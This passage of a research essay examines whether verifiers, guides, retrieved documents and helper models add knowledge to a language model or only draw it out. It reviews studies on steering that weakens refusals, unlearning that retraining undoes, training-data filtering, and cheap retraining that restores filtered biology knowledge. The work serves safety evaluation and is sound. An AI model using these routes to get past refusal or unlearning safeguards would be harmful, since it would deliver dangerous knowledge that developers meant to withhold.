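If a verifier accepts every answer with probability $q$, whether or not the answer is correct, its rates of accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones sum to $q + (1-q) = 1$. Its decisions carry no information about correctness, so it should bring no gain. If a system with a frozen generator still beats a single answer when the verifier's scores are random, the improvement has another cause, such as the chance to rewrite an answer.

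Shuffling the real scores among the candidates for a question is often better than drawing new ones. Shuffling keeps the same spread of scores, so a search that stops or backtracks at a certain score behaves much as it normally would, but the scores no longer match the answers.

Random scores have more effect when they change the generator's weights. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to write text to which a second model, the verifier, assigns high probability. They repeated the training with eight different verifiers, one of which was an untrained network with random weights. The generator trained with that network still won 55.8 per cent of comparisons against its original version, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. The trained verifiers produced win rates from just over 59 to 70 per cent.

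An untrained verifier, which had no knowledge to add, produced more than a quarter of the best verifier's 20-point gain over an even split. An untrained network always gives the same text the same score, so it may have rewarded a surface feature that the judges happened to like.

Mao and colleagues found that the prompt can matter as much as the reward. They trained a model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem, its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs. Without that instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23 per cent.

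If a system does better with its verifier's scores than with random scores, the verifier's scores carry some information about which answers are right. But the generator may already have had that information. A generator that judges its own answers well would pass the same test, even though it can't add any new knowledge.

### Other explanations for a gain

Several faults can make elicitation, or plain luck, look like injection:

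- The answer can leak through the feedback, even if a filter masks it as in *Feedback Friction*.
- The answers may be guessable. Mao and colleagues used questions about invented facts in one of their tasks, and guessing was still right 25 per cent of the time.
- One of the models may have seen the test. Lu and colleagues found that the AIME problems didn't follow the pattern of their other tasks, possibly because some models had met similar problems in training. A verifier that remembers an answer can look as if it had checked one.
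- The verifier may have trained on the subject of the test. When Khalifa and colleagues tried verifiers trained only on mathematics on 86 physics questions, the accuracy with a conventional one dropped substantially at 32 samples, leaving it 8 points (about seven questions) behind their reasoning verifier. A verifier that works only close to its training data may have learned what good answers usually look like.
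- The budgets may be unequal. The comparison needs a version without the verifier's information that gets just as many attempts and just as much computation.

The generator may also be checking its own work already. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73 per cent from DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2 per cent from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A verifier may add little to such a model because the model does some of the checking before it finishes its answer. A small gain would therefore not show which facts the generator or the verifier holds.

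### The smallest sufficient set of controls

To support a claim of injection, researchers need an answer that the generator cannot have learned or inferred, and a comparison in which only the verifier's information about that answer changes. They don't need to use all six designs.

In the valve example, the researcher draws a part number, 4827, at random after the generator's training has ended, keeps it out of the generator's prompt, and puts it in the register that the verifier consults. After running the system, the researcher changes the entry to another random number, 7315, and runs it again with the same models, instructions and budget. If the output changes to 7315, and this pattern holds over a few hundred parts, the register is determining the answer. The generator's abilities can't explain the change, because the generator is the same in both runs.

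This comparison also covers verifiers that write comments, as long as the researcher records whether the comments simply stated the number.

If the output doesn't follow the register, the verifier may have failed to use the register, or the generator may never have proposed 7315. To find out which, the researcher has to count the pools that contain 7315 and do a run with that number added by hand.

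Changing the entry is less conclusive for real facts. If an atlas edited to name Sydney as Australia's capital makes the system answer "Sydney", the atlas influences the output. But the generator may already have contained the right answer, so the result doesn't show that an accurate atlas would have added knowledge the generator lacked.

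## Whether steering can supply dangerous knowledge

Developers train language models to refuse requests for dangerous information, such as help with making a biological weapon. If a guide gets a large model to answer such a request, the facts in the answer may come from the guide or the model. The guide can be small and contain no facts about the subject if it only makes the model more likely to answer. But whoever builds a guide that supplies the facts must already have the dangerous material.

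### Knowledge behind a refusal

Refusal training mostly changes how a model tends to respond to certain requests, but the facts it learned in pretraining can stay in the weights. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model on its parts register and then trains it to decline questions about part numbers. When asked for the valve's part number, the model now refuses 99 per cent of the time and answers 4827 the other 1 per cent.

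Suppose also that a guide makes refusals rare but treats all 10,000 numbers alike. The steered model will then answer 4827 almost every time. This is elicitation, because the guide affects only whether the model answers, and all 13.3 bits of the number come from the large model's weights. If the large model had never seen the register, the steered model would give a random four-digit number.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reviews research showing that outside interventions, including steering, can weaken a model's refusals. The answers a model gives once it stops refusing are only as accurate as its own knowledge, so they may still be wrong.

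Some developers try to go further than refusals by using unlearning, which is extra training meant to delete a subject from a finished model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning actually deletes the information. They count a fact as removed only if the weights no longer carry any information about the answer. This standard is close to the information test for injection.

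Their test uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After unlearning, they retrained Llama 3 8B on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Retraining couldn't teach the model the test facts, so any that came back must still have been in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88 per cent of its original level with every unlearning method they tried, so unlearning had mostly hidden the facts. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing inflates that figure somewhat.

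Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when tested on facts recently added to the model. Invented facts are good for testing injection, but they may make a safeguard look better at removing older knowledge than it is.

Developers may also keep hazardous knowledge in a model deliberately. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that leaves hazardous sentences in the training text and puts a marker before them, so that the model can keep what is useful to legitimate science and still refuse by default. Because such a model already has the knowledge, changing its disposition to refuse is enough to get an informed answer.

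### Models that never learned the subject

*Deep Ignorance* tested the opposite approach of removing the dangerous subject from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying how strictly a filter removed text about dangerous biology.

The strictest filter removed about 8 to 9 per cent of documents by discarding every one that contained at least two terms from a list. A milder version applied the same rule to most of the training data, but in the final stage it passed suspect documents to a small classifier, which put some of them back. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

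The researchers measured what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, using harmless biology questions related to dangerous work. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four options scored 46 per cent. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that presented each option separately, and compared the probabilities the model gave them. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of general ability.

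A low score could still mean that the knowledge was hidden, so the researchers retrained the models and tested them again. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of a subject, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject itself, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked most of the knowledge, because a little retraining would have brought it back if it had only been hidden.

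Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive without any precise information, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents that a filter can catch. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the difference between a disposition and an arbitrary fact.

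#### Larger models and cheaper retraining

The *Deep Ignorance* models were weak even for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the standard test. Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering affects larger models more, though neither tested a model near the frontier.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing individual medical tokens from the training data worked better than removing whole documents. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model wrote that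 bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". A guide that made such a model more willing to discuss medicine would produce more false statements like this.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict parts of protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and this decline grew with model size. Their predictions of other proteins barely changed. When the filter removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models evidently couldn't infer much about them from the rest.

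However, retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the retraining in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if someone already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the larger obstacle for language models. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless proxy dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, whereas most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

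Retraining is another way of adding facts from outside the model, since the new data contains them. It doesn't show that the knowledge was already hidden in the model, only that adding it can take few resources.

### Missing facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use a fact given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. When the abstract supplied the missing facts, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one.

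Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But none of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

One objection is that a person who can find the document doesn't need the model to read it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for simple searches, where they expect the model to add little. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains why the model might add more. If a model has never encountered tigers but has learned about cats, stripes and size, a user can tell it that a tiger is a big striped cat. The model can then use everything else it has learned to draw conclusions about tigers.

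The argument applies even if the developer removed the subject completely, because it already assumes a model that never saw the word "tiger". By the same reasoning, a filter can't remove every dangerous conclusion without also removing the ordinary science those conclusions follow from. Shumailov and colleagues didn't test this experimentally, so their argument doesn't establish how much current models can work out from such definitions.

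*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that retrieve documents before they answer. Every model gave harmful answers most often when one of the documents contained the requested information, even if it came from an ordinary source such as Wikipedia. Models behaved most safely when the documents were irrelevant, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the rise in harmful answers. Some models also became somewhat more harmful when the documents were related to the request but lacked the answer, which suggests that retrieval can change a model's willingness to give harmful answers as well as the information it has. The total rise therefore overstates the effect of the added information.

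### A specialist helper that holds the content

A small model trained on the text that a developer filtered out could put that content into the large model's output. Most of the danger would then come from the small model, and the large model would contribute fluent language and general reasoning.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built something close to this so that one model could offer a sensitive subject to trusted users and withhold it from everyone else. Their network had 800 million parameters and four add-on modules of about 49 million parameters each, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training directed specialist text on each subject mainly to that subject's module.

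Switching a module off made the network predict text on the module's subject about as badly as a model never trained on it. With the module on, the network did about as well as a model trained separately to include the subject. This held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, so a small component can hold much of what a larger network uses for a specialist subject.

The result is only indirect evidence about guides. The modules work inside the network instead of adjusting its token probabilities. They were also trained together with the core, which itself learned from some of the specialist text, whereas a separately trained guide would have to work with a model that had never adapted to it. The main measure was how well the network predicted specialist text, which can improve by getting the style right as well as the facts.

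Memory Decoder, the small guide trained to imitate a retrieval system, did work through token probabilities, though its tests didn't isolate facts that only the guide held. Together, the two studies make it very likely that a specialist helper could add knowledge the base model lacks. They don't show how accurate or useful the result would be on a dangerous subject.

Specialist biology models already exist, and their developers typically release the weights. Testing a general language model alone would not show what a user could do with the two kinds of model together.

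### What capability tests should measure

*BioTIER* (2026) is a benchmark of refusals, meant to help developers block dangerous biology without blocking useful science. Refusal rates don't show whether a model has dangerous knowledge, because a model can refuse every question in such a test and still be capable of answering them all.

A model can refuse often even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Rathi and Radford gave their models the same training to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, although it had far less medical knowledge. They suggest that it only needed to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. An evaluator who took refusals as evidence of concealed knowledge would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

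A developer can measure a model's knowledge by testing a version without refusal training, or by retraining the model on independent facts, as Deeb and Roger did. For biology models trained on filtered data, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposes checking how much computation it takes to restore the excluded knowledge and whether the model's internal states already contain it.

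The test should also cover the documents, tools and helper models that a user could realistically add, because a narrower test can miss knowledge that the whole system reveals. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) placed invented personal details in a model's weights, its prompt or a searchable store, and let the model act as an agent that could use tools. Two established benchmarks, which look only for knowledge in the weights, detected no leak when the details were in the prompt or the store. The agent revealed them on 22 to 86 per cent of queries, sometimes in a tool's output but not in the final answer. The study tested private facts on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to hazardous knowledge in larger systems.

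If a combined system exceeds a danger threshold, the evaluator can find the source of the dangerous knowledge by giving the document or helper to one part of the system and withholding it from the other. A remedy aimed at the wrong source would do little, such as filtering the large model's data when the content came from a helper, or restricting the helper when the large model already held it.

Which combinations are realistic depends on how the developer releases the model.

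| What a user can do | Open weights | Closed interface |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among several answers | Yes | Yes |
| Add documents or comments | Yes | Yes, but the developer can screen them |
| Change token probabilities with a guide | Yes | Only as far as the interface allows |
| Retrain the model | Yes | Only if the developer offers it |

According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, suppressing knowledge after training is a plausible safeguard only when users must go through interfaces that the developer monitors. Anyone who has the weights can bypass the monitoring, so it matters more that the model lacks the knowledge when its weights are available.

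Filtering can help behind a closed interface too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could serve one filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. The company could withdraw that access at any time, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A test of an open model therefore has to account for documents and helpers that appear after its release.
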